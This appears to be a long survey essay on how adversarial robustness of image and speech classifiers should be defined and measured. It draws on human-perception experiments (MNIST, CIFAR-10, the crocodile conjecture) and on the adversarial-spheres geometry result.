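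The effect on a test score can be large. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the attacker may move each one by up to 2.5. The table gives the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, both for the perfect classifier and for a useless one that always answers 1.

| Definition | Perfect classifier | Always answers 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 25% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | 25% | 50% |
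| Error region | 0% | 62.5% |

The useless classifier is more robust than the perfect one under the prediction-change definition. The corrupted-instance definition correctly ranks the perfect classifier higher, but still counts a quarter of its inputs as failures.

These definitions can also make a classifier look better than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only when certain switches in a long row are all on. Suppose the true rule involves ten switches, and a program learns a rule that requires those ten and 90 others. On random settings of the switches, the learned rule is right 99.9% of the time, since both rules nearly always output "no". By their formula for prediction change, an attacker must flip about 50 switches on average to change the learned rule's output, which makes the rule look very robust. But the attacker can make it wrong with about five flips,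 by turning on whichever of the ten switches are off. The correct answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still outputs "no".

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, which is the right one for anyone who wants to know whether a classifier is wrong. Its drawback is that it requires knowing c(x′), the true label of an input that may never have existed before. They suggest keeping it as the definition and using the other two as approximations when the true label is unavailable. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) draws the same contrast in different terms. "Exact-in-the-ball" robustness requires the classifier to be correct at every point within the budget, while "constant-in-the-ball" robustness requires it to be correct about the original and then keep its answer. A constant-in-the-ball guarantee ensures that the classifier's answer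 is stable, but achieving it can reduce accuracy.

### Digits that change while the classifier's answer does not

Some real networks resemble the learned rule with its 100 switches. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to a handwritten digit that make people read it as a different digit but don't change the classifier's answer. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes.

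For each original digit, their program searched the images of other digits, allowing small shifts and rotations, for the closest match and used it to guide the alteration. The team made 100 altered digits this way for each type of limit they tested. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

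All the evaluators agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. With changes limited to 0.3 of the brightness range, the program changed the digit that people saw in 21% of cases, and the author, working by hand, did so in 26%. At a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. When the limit was on the number of pixels changed, the program succeeded in 55% of cases, and its successful alterations changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels.

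Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the successful alterations. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network gave the same new label as people in 33% of cases, while a network trained on attacks of that size never did. Another defended network had a worst-case accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the digits that they read differently after alterations at that budget.

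The most telling case is a network whose developers had proved that it was accurate on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program within this limit, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. It matched what people now saw in only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and in 12% of those altered by hand. The developers had correctly proved that the network would keep its answer, but a change within that limit can alter which answer is right.

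A budget of 0.4 is large, almost 13 times the 8/255 used for colour photographs, but a smaller budget only reduces the problem. Even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did. No simple limit on pixel changes is enough in general. In one of the paper's examples, pasting a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph is, by a common measure of distance, no larger a change than adding faint noise to the whole picture. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise. A measure that always ranked such changes properly would place every picture of a goldfinch closer to any other picture of a goldfinch than to a picture of anything else, so one could classify any picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues prove along these lines that constructing such a measure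 is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### Attacked photographs that people misread too

A budget of 8/255 seems safe for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distances between images with different labels in four standard datasets and found that, except for a handful of noisy examples, these images are three to seven times the usual budget apart. So a classifier could in principle label every photograph in the datasets correctly and keep the same answer for any change within the budget. But these distances are only between collected images, so they don't rule out that an attacker could make a new image, close to a photograph of a horse, in which people see something else.

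Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this happens. They trained the network that ranked as best defended on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They estimated from many smaller training runs that worst-case accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. To find out why, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each of the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that the network got wrong, and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the original images too.

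The labellers' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each labeller's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, had given the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. They call 39% of these "deceptive" because most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

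| The 10,000 test images after the attack | Number |
|---|---|
| The network gives the original label | 7,371 |
| The network is wrong, but the original label still fits | 1,902 |
| Most people make the same "mistake" as the network | about 284 |
| The image shows no clear object | about 443 |

If people were also right about the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

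The human figure of about 90% comes from images altered to exploit weaknesses in the network, so it does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. The labellers also misread some of the originals, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. They were three members of the team that trained the network, which makes them a small and hardly neutral panel. Bartoldson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by putting some of the images online as a public quiz. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling for networks may therefore be partly luck. The deceptive images, in which people confidently saw the same wrong object as the network, are harder to explain away. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases within the same budget,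 including a house that both the model and human observers overwhelmingly took for a road.

A deceptive image is poor evidence against the network, whether the true label is what people see or what was photographed. Suppose the original was a photograph of a horse, the altered version looks like a deer to everyone, and the network labels it "deer". If the true label is what people see, c(x′) is "deer" and the network is right. If it is what was photographed, c(x′) is still "horse", because editing the file doesn't change what was in front of the camera. On that reading, truth proximity always holds and the network is wrong. But people are wrong too, and the picture may no longer contain enough information for anyone to do better. By Baker's conditions, that would not be a malfunction, because the task would have become impossible.

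People see no clear object in an ambiguous image, so by the human standard it belongs in the garbage class of Tramèr and colleagues. We can therefore criticise only the network's confidence, as with static.

### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

Kamberov (2025), *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, shows that for some tasks no classifier can avoid giving different labels to some pair of inputs that people cannot tell apart. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers. In one example, a network called MobileNetV2 labelled one picture a Persian cat and the other a tabby, which many people would say must be a failure whatever the true label is.

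The reason is that people may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still easily tell A from C. Suppose each lamp in a long row is 1% brighter than the one before, and observers notice only differences of 2% or more. They can't tell neighbouring lamps apart, but they can see that the last is far brighter than the first. Any classifier that labels the first lamp "dim" and the last one "bright" has to change its answer somewhere along the row, and there it gives different labels to two lamps that nobody can tell apart, however much it has been trained. Kamberov calls a classification problem with m labels well defined only if some classifier uses all m labels without giving different labels to any indistinguishable pair. That requires the inputs to fall into at least m groups, with no chain of indistinguishable pairs linking one group to another.

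Photographs can form chains too. A picture of a cat can fade into a picture of a dog in 255 steps, none of which changes any pixel value by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. Most people would not notice a single step. A classifier that labels the original cat and dog pictures correctly must therefore switch labels between two consecutive pictures that most people could not tell apart.

The network that called the altered panda a gibbon still made an error. In the fade from cat to dog, a good classifier changes its label near the middle, where people are unsure. But people have no doubt that the altered panda is a panda. Kamberov's argument shows that some splits are unavoidable, but not that they have to occur in pictures with an obvious label.

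When a category depends on facts beyond appearance, a classifier can be more useful if it separates inputs that people cannot tell apart. For example, two mushrooms may look identical to every expert although only one is poisonous, and users would want the classifier to label each correctly. Whether people can tell two inputs apart is therefore a good test of error only where human perception determines the label, or where we have other reasons to believe that the relevant fact has not changed.

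### What worst-case accuracy counts

Worst-case accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, with testers comparing the classifier's answer to the label of the original input. This is still normal practice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) score networks this way at 8/255 in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and say that the changes that fool networks do not fool humans. That is a fair description of attacks on undefended networks, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks on the best-defended network fool humans too.

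The measure can wrongly count an error when people would also label the altered picture differently, as with the deceptive images. It can also wrongly count a success when people would change their label but the network keeps its old one, as with the altered digits. The 79.49% figure corrects only for the first mistake, because the labellers looked only at images the network had got wrong. Nobody checked whether small changes to any of the other 7,371 images could make people label them differently while the network kept its old label.

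Removing the deceptive images may also understate the network's errors. Suppose the change from horse to deer happens gradually. If the network switches to "deer" while people still clearly see a horse, then it is plainly wrong about a less altered picture that is also within the budget. The attack went past that picture to a more extreme one. So when an attack produces an invalid image, it hasn't shown that the network fails near that photograph, but the network may still fail there.

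Several researchers have proposed better measures. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) lists one definition that allows the attacker only changes that keep the true label. This is what most people mean by an adversarial example, but it requires someone to judge the altered images. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes requiring a classifier to keep its answer only where the best possible classifier for the data would keep its own. The perfect classifier in the number example would then pass. But nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs, so researchers cannot calculate this measure directly from data.

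The practical alternative is to show people a sample of the attacked images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for one attack at several levels of difficulty, with six people and 25 images per level. The participants were right more than 93% of the time at every level, which is good evidence that the images had kept their labels. When an attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, this check is the only safeguard, and *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a protocol for running it with enough reliable participants.

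How much the doubtful labels matter depends on the score. An ordinary network with a worst-case accuracy of 0.0% fails on thousands of pictures that anyone can read, and doubtful labels cannot explain those failures. The best defended network loses about 26 points, of which about seven come from images whose labels are in doubt. The other 19 or so come from pictures that people could read, although the network gets some of these wrong even without an attack. A lead of one or two points at the top of the leaderboard is smaller than the uncertainty about the labels, so a buyer should not choose between two networks on that basis.

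## Test what people see, and compare them with the machine fairly

When we show people a sample of attacked images, the labels they give depend on how we run the test. People can give the same altered photograph one label after a glance and another after ten seconds. They also answer differently when they can name anything than when they must pick one of two labels.

The right test conditions depend on the purpose. To judge a classifier by the human standard, we need the label that people give when they see the image on a good screen with no time limit. To find out whether people and classifiers respond to the same patterns, we have to put both under similar constraints, because a person who studies a picture is doing more than a network does in one pass. Most of the experiments below had the second purpose, but people often cite them as if they had the first.

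### Altered photographs at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs altered to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image increasingly towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail viewers would miss. Each session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns to cut short further visual processing. The viewer then pressed one of two buttons.

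The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit, and viewers could notice it on the screen. A change that strong might cause mistakes just by degrading the picture, so as a control the team turned the same change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped change is equally strong, but it altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the attacks fooled them on 57% to 89%. People made more mistakes with the attack than with the flipped version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) put this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points for 38 participants and the same three pairs. All seven researchers also worked on that paper.

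In another test, neither available answer was correct. Viewers might see an airplane that the team had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the category the team had targeted more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. Simple damage to the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the attack must have added something that viewers associated with the targeted category.

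With unlimited time, people generally gave these pictures their original labels. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, complain that readers often take the study as proof that adversarial examples exist for people. They note that viewers were right only about 75% of the time even on unaltered pictures, where chance was 50%, and that the two categories in each pair were related in meaning. The pictures also spanned about 14 degrees of the visual field, while the sharpest part of vision covers about two. They call these choices sensible for detecting a small effect but a poor guide to ordinary recognition. An answer given after 63 milliseconds also can't set the human standard, because the same viewers would correct it if they looked for longer.

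### Subtle changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues list three weaknesses in the brief-viewing experiment. Viewers had only two buttons, so they could not report seeing a third thing. The changes to the pictures were larger than those in most attacks on networks. The attack might also have hidden the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the flipped version would hide them less well. This last worry has some support, because people who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked still mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures, against 8.9% of the controls.

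The team therefore designed a different task. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the copy that looked more like, say, a cat. Both copies showed the same object, so the object itself could not guide the choice. There were three versions, each with nearly 400 participants, and the changes ranged from 2/255 to 16/255:

- Both copies showed a cat. The team had altered one to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it.
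- Both copies showed something other than a cat. One carried a change towards "cat", and the other carried the same change mirrored from left to right.
- Both copies again showed something else. One carried a change towards "cat" and the other a change towards "truck", and participants picked the more cat-like copy in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others.

People picked the copy that the networks favoured about 53 to 55% of the time in the first version and 55 to 57% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The preference grew with the size of the change and appeared for every category the team tested.

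These results are hard to dismiss as due to haste or unusually large changes, since the range of changes spans the usual budget of 8/255. But the effect is small. Changes of this kind usually reverse a network's answer, while they altered only about one in twenty of people's choices. Participants were also only comparing two pictures, so choosing the more cat-like of two elephants doesn't mean they mistook an elephant for a cat.

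### Which labels to offer, and how to score the answers

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. Many of their images came from Nguyen and colleagues, who had described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing anyone. In the first experiment, about 200 people saw 48 patterned images. Each came with two labels, the network's own and one drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. People picked the network's label 74% of the time.

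A random alternative makes the task easy, since anyone can see that a round golden blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone anticipated this, so in a second experiment they offered the network's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". They then offered all 48 labels at once, and in one version asked "What is this?" without mentioning a machine. Other experiments used images of static, altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures.

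For most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed, which gives a very different impression.

| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
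|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| The same, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| The same, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
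| Textured objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap is widest with 48 labels. Someone guessing blindly matches the network on one image in 48 on average, so the method counted participants who matched it on two as above chance, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues point out that this method would count 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 real participants agreed with it on half of the images.

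Firestone answered in a signed review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. If a trial finds that 95% of dieters lose weight, it is false to claim that the diet is totally ineffective, even if most of them lose very little. Likewise, if about 90% of participants beat chance, when only 45% would do so by guessing, the images cannot be totally unrecognisable. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues accept that the data support this modest conclusion. But they note that Zhou and Firestone had also called the agreement "surprisingly universal", which an average of 10% does not support.

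Both measures are sound, but judging a classifier requires the average rate at which people choose its label. The share of participants who score above chance shows that an image contains something most people can connect with the network's label. It doesn't show that they would choose that label, and with 48 labels to choose from, they did so about one time in ten.

Dujmović and colleagues ran new experiments to find out where the remaining agreement came from. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano". Participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a glowing orange curve. Agreement was 49.8% when the alternative labels were random, but fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, across ten images with similar alternatives like these.

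Firestone objected that the researchers had picked rival labels that looked right to them, so it was no surprise that other people liked the same ones. He added that nobody had claimed people would choose the network's label over all 999 others. This is a fair defence of what Zhou and Firestone concluded, but people still responded differently from the network. The orange curve suggests a whole group of objects to people, whereas the network gave one label a confidence above 99%, even though its 1,000 labels include all of these rivals.

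The choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each category. Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people to pick the best and worst likenesses in ten categories. A second group agreed with the network well above chance on the best likenesses and below chance on the worst, although the network was confident about all of them. Firestone replied that Zhou and Firestone had predicted such a mixture and had used the images that Nguyen and colleagues published, rather than picking their own. Their 74% is therefore a reasonable estimate for that collection, but not for attacks in general. Agreement was no better than chance on another set of images, which Dujmović and colleagues generated themselves, and Firestone accepted that result.

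The journal's reviewers asked whether networks agree with one another any better than they agree with people. If they don't, low agreement between people and a network isn't evidence of a difference specific to people. Dujmović and colleagues therefore collected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks confidently gave the same label. Human agreement with those labels was still poor.

### Free answers or forced choices

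Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue in *Can you hear me now?* that insensitive tests of human perception can also exaggerate the difference between people and machines. We can inspect a machine's output, but people often know more than they can report. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain cannot say how a line in front of them is oriented, yet answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical. Asking people to describe what they perceive would miss that knowledge.

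Lepori and Firestone used speech as their test case. Researchers had earlier garbled voice commands by removing the parts of the sound that a speech-recognition program did not use. The program still recognised the commands, but no listener could write them down, and the researchers called them unintelligible to people. Lepori and Firestone garbled new phrases with the same software, recruited 100 people for each of five experiments, and had them choose between two answers.

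| Task | Correct answers (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Pick the clip with speech over the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% |
| Solve a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The listeners in the last result must have understood more than one word. A listener who catches only "minus" can guess that the smaller number is the answer, but listeners were right 67.8% of the time on the sums where that strategy gives the wrong answer.

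So it is wrong to conclude either that people hear only noise or that they hear what the program recognizes. If listeners either knew the answer or guessed evenly between the two options, a score of 64.6% means that they knew the answer to about 29% of the sums. The owner of a phone under attack also doesn't have two options to choose from. The most relevant figure for whether the owner would notice a hidden command is the 62.2% for single clips, although the people in that test were listening for speech.

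Forced choices show whether people pick up any information at all, and free answers show what they would ordinarily say. Lepori and Firestone add that sensitive tests can also confirm a difference, because if people fail even a forced choice, we can be more confident that they do not perceive what the machine detects. To judge a classifier, we need people's ordinary answers, including that they see nothing recognisable to label. Borji (2026) provides a "cannot tell" button for this reason in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. Borji's images have the opposite problem from the panda. The changes are so large that people struggle to recognise the object, but the network still labels it correctly. Only five people have taken the test so far.

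### Eyes, screens and raw numbers

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even with "gibbon" as one of two options. They argue that we can learn little from this about how people recognise animals. A network receives the pixel values directly, whereas a person has to look at a screen. Such changes are often too small for the screen to display, and the eye cannot resolve many of those the screen does display. People may therefore resist the attack because their eyesight is limited, not because they have a better idea of what a panda is.

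That is a good reason not to treat the panda as proof of a deep difference between human and machine recognition, but "gibbon" is still the wrong label. If the right answer depends on what people see, a change that nobody can see does not alter it, whatever the reason they cannot see it. The argument is more useful to engineers, who may be able to discard information that people could not perceive. According to Lepori and Firestone, the designers of an ultrasonic attack on speech recognition suggested that microphones could suppress the frequencies people cannot hear.

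Eyesight also cannot explain every difference between people's answers and the machine's. People can easily see the patterned images and hear the garbled speech, but they seldom give the machine's answer unless the answer choices lead them to it.

### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos think the word "adversarial" has become too loose in discussions of human vision. They hold attacks on people to the standard that researchers apply to attacks on networks. An attacker should be able to start with any picture that people recognise, name any other category in advance, and get people to see that category after a tiny change. Attackers can routinely do this to networks. For example, Wichmann and Geirhos made a standard network label a photograph of bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile" by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of the brightness range.

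Their crocodile conjecture is that no change this small can make people classify the bananas as a crocodile. Their reason is that people recognise objects mainly by shape, which tiny changes cannot alter much. By their definition, hard pictures, ambiguous pictures and optical illusions are not counterexamples. The duck-rabbit drawing is ambiguous because of its particular lines, and nobody can turn an arbitrary photograph into such a drawing with a 1% change.

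They would like someone to prove them wrong, and they specify how:

1. Viewers must choose between "banana" and "crocodile".
2. They must see the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.
3. The picture must appear in the centre of their vision.
4. No pixel value may change by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They do not say how many viewers would have to answer "crocodile", but a shift of a few percentage points would hardly count as classifying the bananas as a crocodile. None of the experiments so far meets the conditions. Elsayed and colleagues used shorter viewing times, related categories and changes more than ten times as large. Veerabadran and colleagues used changes below the limit in some trials, but they asked which of two pictures looked more like a category rather than what a picture showed. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiment, the attacked photographs that most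 labellers misread were only 32 pixels wide, and the changes could be about three times the limit.

The conjecture is plausible, though the lack of a counterexample is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody can compute which change to a picture would most mislead a brain, as attackers do for a network, and people's answers vary from trial to trial and depend on what they have just seen. Researchers have therefore had to build their attacks on networks and hope that they also fool people. Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that people remain highly vulnerable even with unlimited time, but to changes that attacks on networks do not find. If so, the conjecture is false and we do not know how to show it. We can still judge a classifier without settling this, because the human standard requires only that people recognise the picture in question, as they do with the bananas, even if something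 else could fool them.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

All these experiments used images that fool ordinary networks. Training a network to resist attacks might bring its labels closer to people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4/255. They used "controversial stimuli", images made so that two classifiers disagree about them. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two classifiers gave high probabilities to different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Earlier researchers had changed pixels directly, but people often could not recognise the resulting images when both classifiers were robust. The generator's images look odd but contain object-like forms.

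The eight categories gave 56 ordered pairs, and the four classifiers could be paired in six ways. Three images for each combination made 1,008 in total. Each of 60 participants judged 168 images without a time limit, choosing between the two classifiers' labels and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made to make it disagree with another classifier. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. This looks very bad for the classifiers, since random guessing would do as well.

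However, the study's design produces most of the contrast. Reznik and colleagues kept only images on which the two classifiers gave opposite answers, and participants could choose only between those answers. Every human choice therefore agrees with one classifier and disagrees with the other, so their rates of agreement with people must average 50% whatever people see. The four classifiers' scores do average 50%. The same constraint applies to the images on which all ten viewers agreed and to the answers that people marked as certain, and average agreement stayed near 50% there too, as expected.

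Reznik and colleagues reply that no individual classifier had to score 50%. They simulated participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, and that classifier then scored 85.5% to 87.9%. They are right, but the scores then show only that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others. Four excellent classifiers could produce the same scores as four poor ones, because the search looks for the rare images on which they differ.

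The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make or choose the images, so the design doesn't force their agreement with participants towards 50%. Reznik and colleagues took them from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet and left out close relatives of the original four. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual participant on 67.3% of the images, while two participants agreed with each other on 81.3%, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached 73.2%.

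This comparison is fairer, but the images are still not a neutral sample. The search looked for pictures that robust classifiers label differently, with no equivalent search for pictures that people label differently. The same pictures are probably hard for other classifiers with similar training, and the 17 agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. The 14-point gap therefore applies to images selected to be hard for this kind of network, and it could be much smaller on ordinary photographs. Participants also could not answer "neither", and because the pictures show no real object, viewers' judgments are the only standard for the right label.

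Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher worst-case accuracy did not agree with people more often. Seventeen is a small sample for detecting such a trend, but the trend may not exist, because training against attacks teaches a classifier to keep its answer the same when an ordinary photograph is changed slightly, and these images are not close to any ordinary photograph. A buyer who needs a classifier to label unfamiliar pictures the way people would cannot rely on its leaderboard rank and has to compare its labels with people's.

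### What a biased choice shows

When an attack designed for networks also changes people's answers, they may be making the same mistake as the network. Alternatively, the attack may have changed what the picture shows, for example by giving a dog a slightly more cat-like texture, and people are right to respond to the change. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their attacks broke up the edges of objects, strengthened other edges and altered textures.

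The brief-viewing experiment is evidence that people and classifiers can make the same mistake. The picture still showed a spider, so viewers who took it for a snake at a glance were wrong, and they could correct themselves by looking longer.

In the side-by-side experiments, by contrast, the people who agreed with the networks made no mistake. If people are asked which of two copies looks more like a cat, and neither shows a cat, the right answer is the one with slightly more of a cat's texture. Veerabadran and colleagues distinguish the predominant signal, which comes from the original object, from the subordinate signal that the attack adds. Both signals influence people, but the object still determines what they say the picture shows, whereas the subordinate signal determines the network's label.

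This makes the network's error less strange, because it is responding to more than noise, but it is still an error. Someone who says "it's an elephant, though this copy is a bit more like a clock" has used all the evidence and labelled the picture correctly, while a network that outputs "clock" has given more weight to the weaker evidence.

A picture's correct label changes only if people who look carefully give it a new one, and then only for categories that depend on appearance. Elsayed and colleagues point out that showing that people with unlimited time have been fooled will require a better source of truth than human labels, such as the highway authority's records for a stop sign.

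## Decide which inputs the standard covers

Even if everyone agrees that an altered photograph still shows a panda, a supplier can object that the classifier wasn't built for such pictures. People usually make this objection by calling the picture "out of distribution". That phrase has at least four meanings, and an altered image can fit one but not another, so we have to ask which meaning, if any, would excuse the error.

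### Four meanings of "out of distribution"

- *Impossible.* The training distribution could never produce the input. This is hard to show for photographs. A camera's sensor adds some random noise to every pixel value, so in principle a camera could produce almost any picture, including the altered panda.
- *Improbable.* The distribution could produce the input but hardly ever does. This has to refer to a kind of picture, such as pandas on ski slopes, because every individual photograph is improbable. The same 3,072 numbers will almost certainly never come up again.
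- *Off the surface.* Natural images fill only a thin sheet, which researchers call the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in one CIFAR-10 category vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, although each consists of 3,072 numbers. An attack can push a picture in any of the other directions.
- *Chosen.* Someone picked the input because of how the classifier responds to it. The input itself may be a perfectly ordinary photograph.

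| Input | Impossible | Improbable | Off the surface | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong, which an attacker submits again and again | No | No | No | Yes |
| A holiday photograph of a panda on a ski slope | No | Yes | No | No |
| Static from a faulty camera | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| The altered panda | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Yes |

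Software for detecting out-of-distribution inputs also depends on what "out-of-distribution" means. Borji tried several detectors on heavily altered images that people struggled to recognise but the network still labelled correctly. The detectors that rely on the network's output flagged none of them. Another detector, which compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to ordinary ones, flagged all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it. An input can therefore lie far from the training data and still get the right label.

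### The argument that nothing is owed outside the training distribution

A supplier who wants to excuse adversarial errors in general can argue as follows:

1. The training images are all that a classifier has to go on.
2. They support predictions only about further images from the same distribution.
3. It is unfair to hold a product to a standard that nothing in its making could have secured.
4. Adversarial examples do not come from that distribution, so errors on them are not failures.

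Step 2 is right because a test score only estimates accuracy on new draws from the same distribution, so reading more into it is the reader's mistake.

Step 1 is too strong. Engineers know more than the original images show, such as that adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda never makes it a picture of a gibbon. They can use this knowledge in training by adding altered images with the original labels. The best defended network on RobustBench got its resistance from this kind of training, so step 3 excuses much less than it seems to.

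Step 3 also leaves out the supplier's choice of where to sell the product. Suppose a company trains a stop-sign detector on summer photographs and sells it in Norway. When the detector fails in winter, the company cannot excuse the failure by saying the training data had no snow. The standard depends on what safety engineers call operating conditions, the conditions in which people have good reason to use the classifier, rather than on the training distribution, which describes how engineers made it.

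Step 4 is true by definition if "not from that distribution" means "chosen", but then it also applies to ordinary photographs. Under the other meanings, it is a factual claim that we can test only where we know the distribution exactly.

### Errors on two spheres

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task with a known distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point with n coordinates on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on. Both spheres are equally likely, and so are all the points on each. The distance from the centre determines the right label, so human perception plays no part. Points at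 any distance other than 1 or 1.3 never occur under this distribution.

The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, each with 500 coordinates. The network made no errors on 20 million new random points. The team then searched for errors with a gradient attack that pulled the point back onto its sphere after every step, which kept the true label the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

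These errors are possible inputs that lie exactly on the surface, and each is as likely as any other point on its sphere. They are unusual only because someone searched for them. Step 4 is therefore false as a general claim about adversarial examples.

Errors this rare can still be close to almost every point because, on a sphere with many coordinates, most of the surface lies near the equator. On an ordinary globe, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches only about 11 degrees from the pole. With 500 coordinates, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches about 84 degrees, almost to the equator. The squares of the 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction we call "north", and so close to the edge of the cap.

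A cap is also the arrangement that keeps a given amount of error as far away as possible on average. From this Gilmer and colleagues derive a limit that applies to every classifier on this task:

average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and must be at least one half. A share p of a normal distribution falls below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With 500 coordinates, the limit is as follows.

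| Error rate on the inner sphere | Φ⁻¹(p) | Greatest average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | about 0.10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75 | about 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | about 0.23 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only a little more than doubles the distance. The team trained networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and all came close to the limit, so no particular design caused the result.

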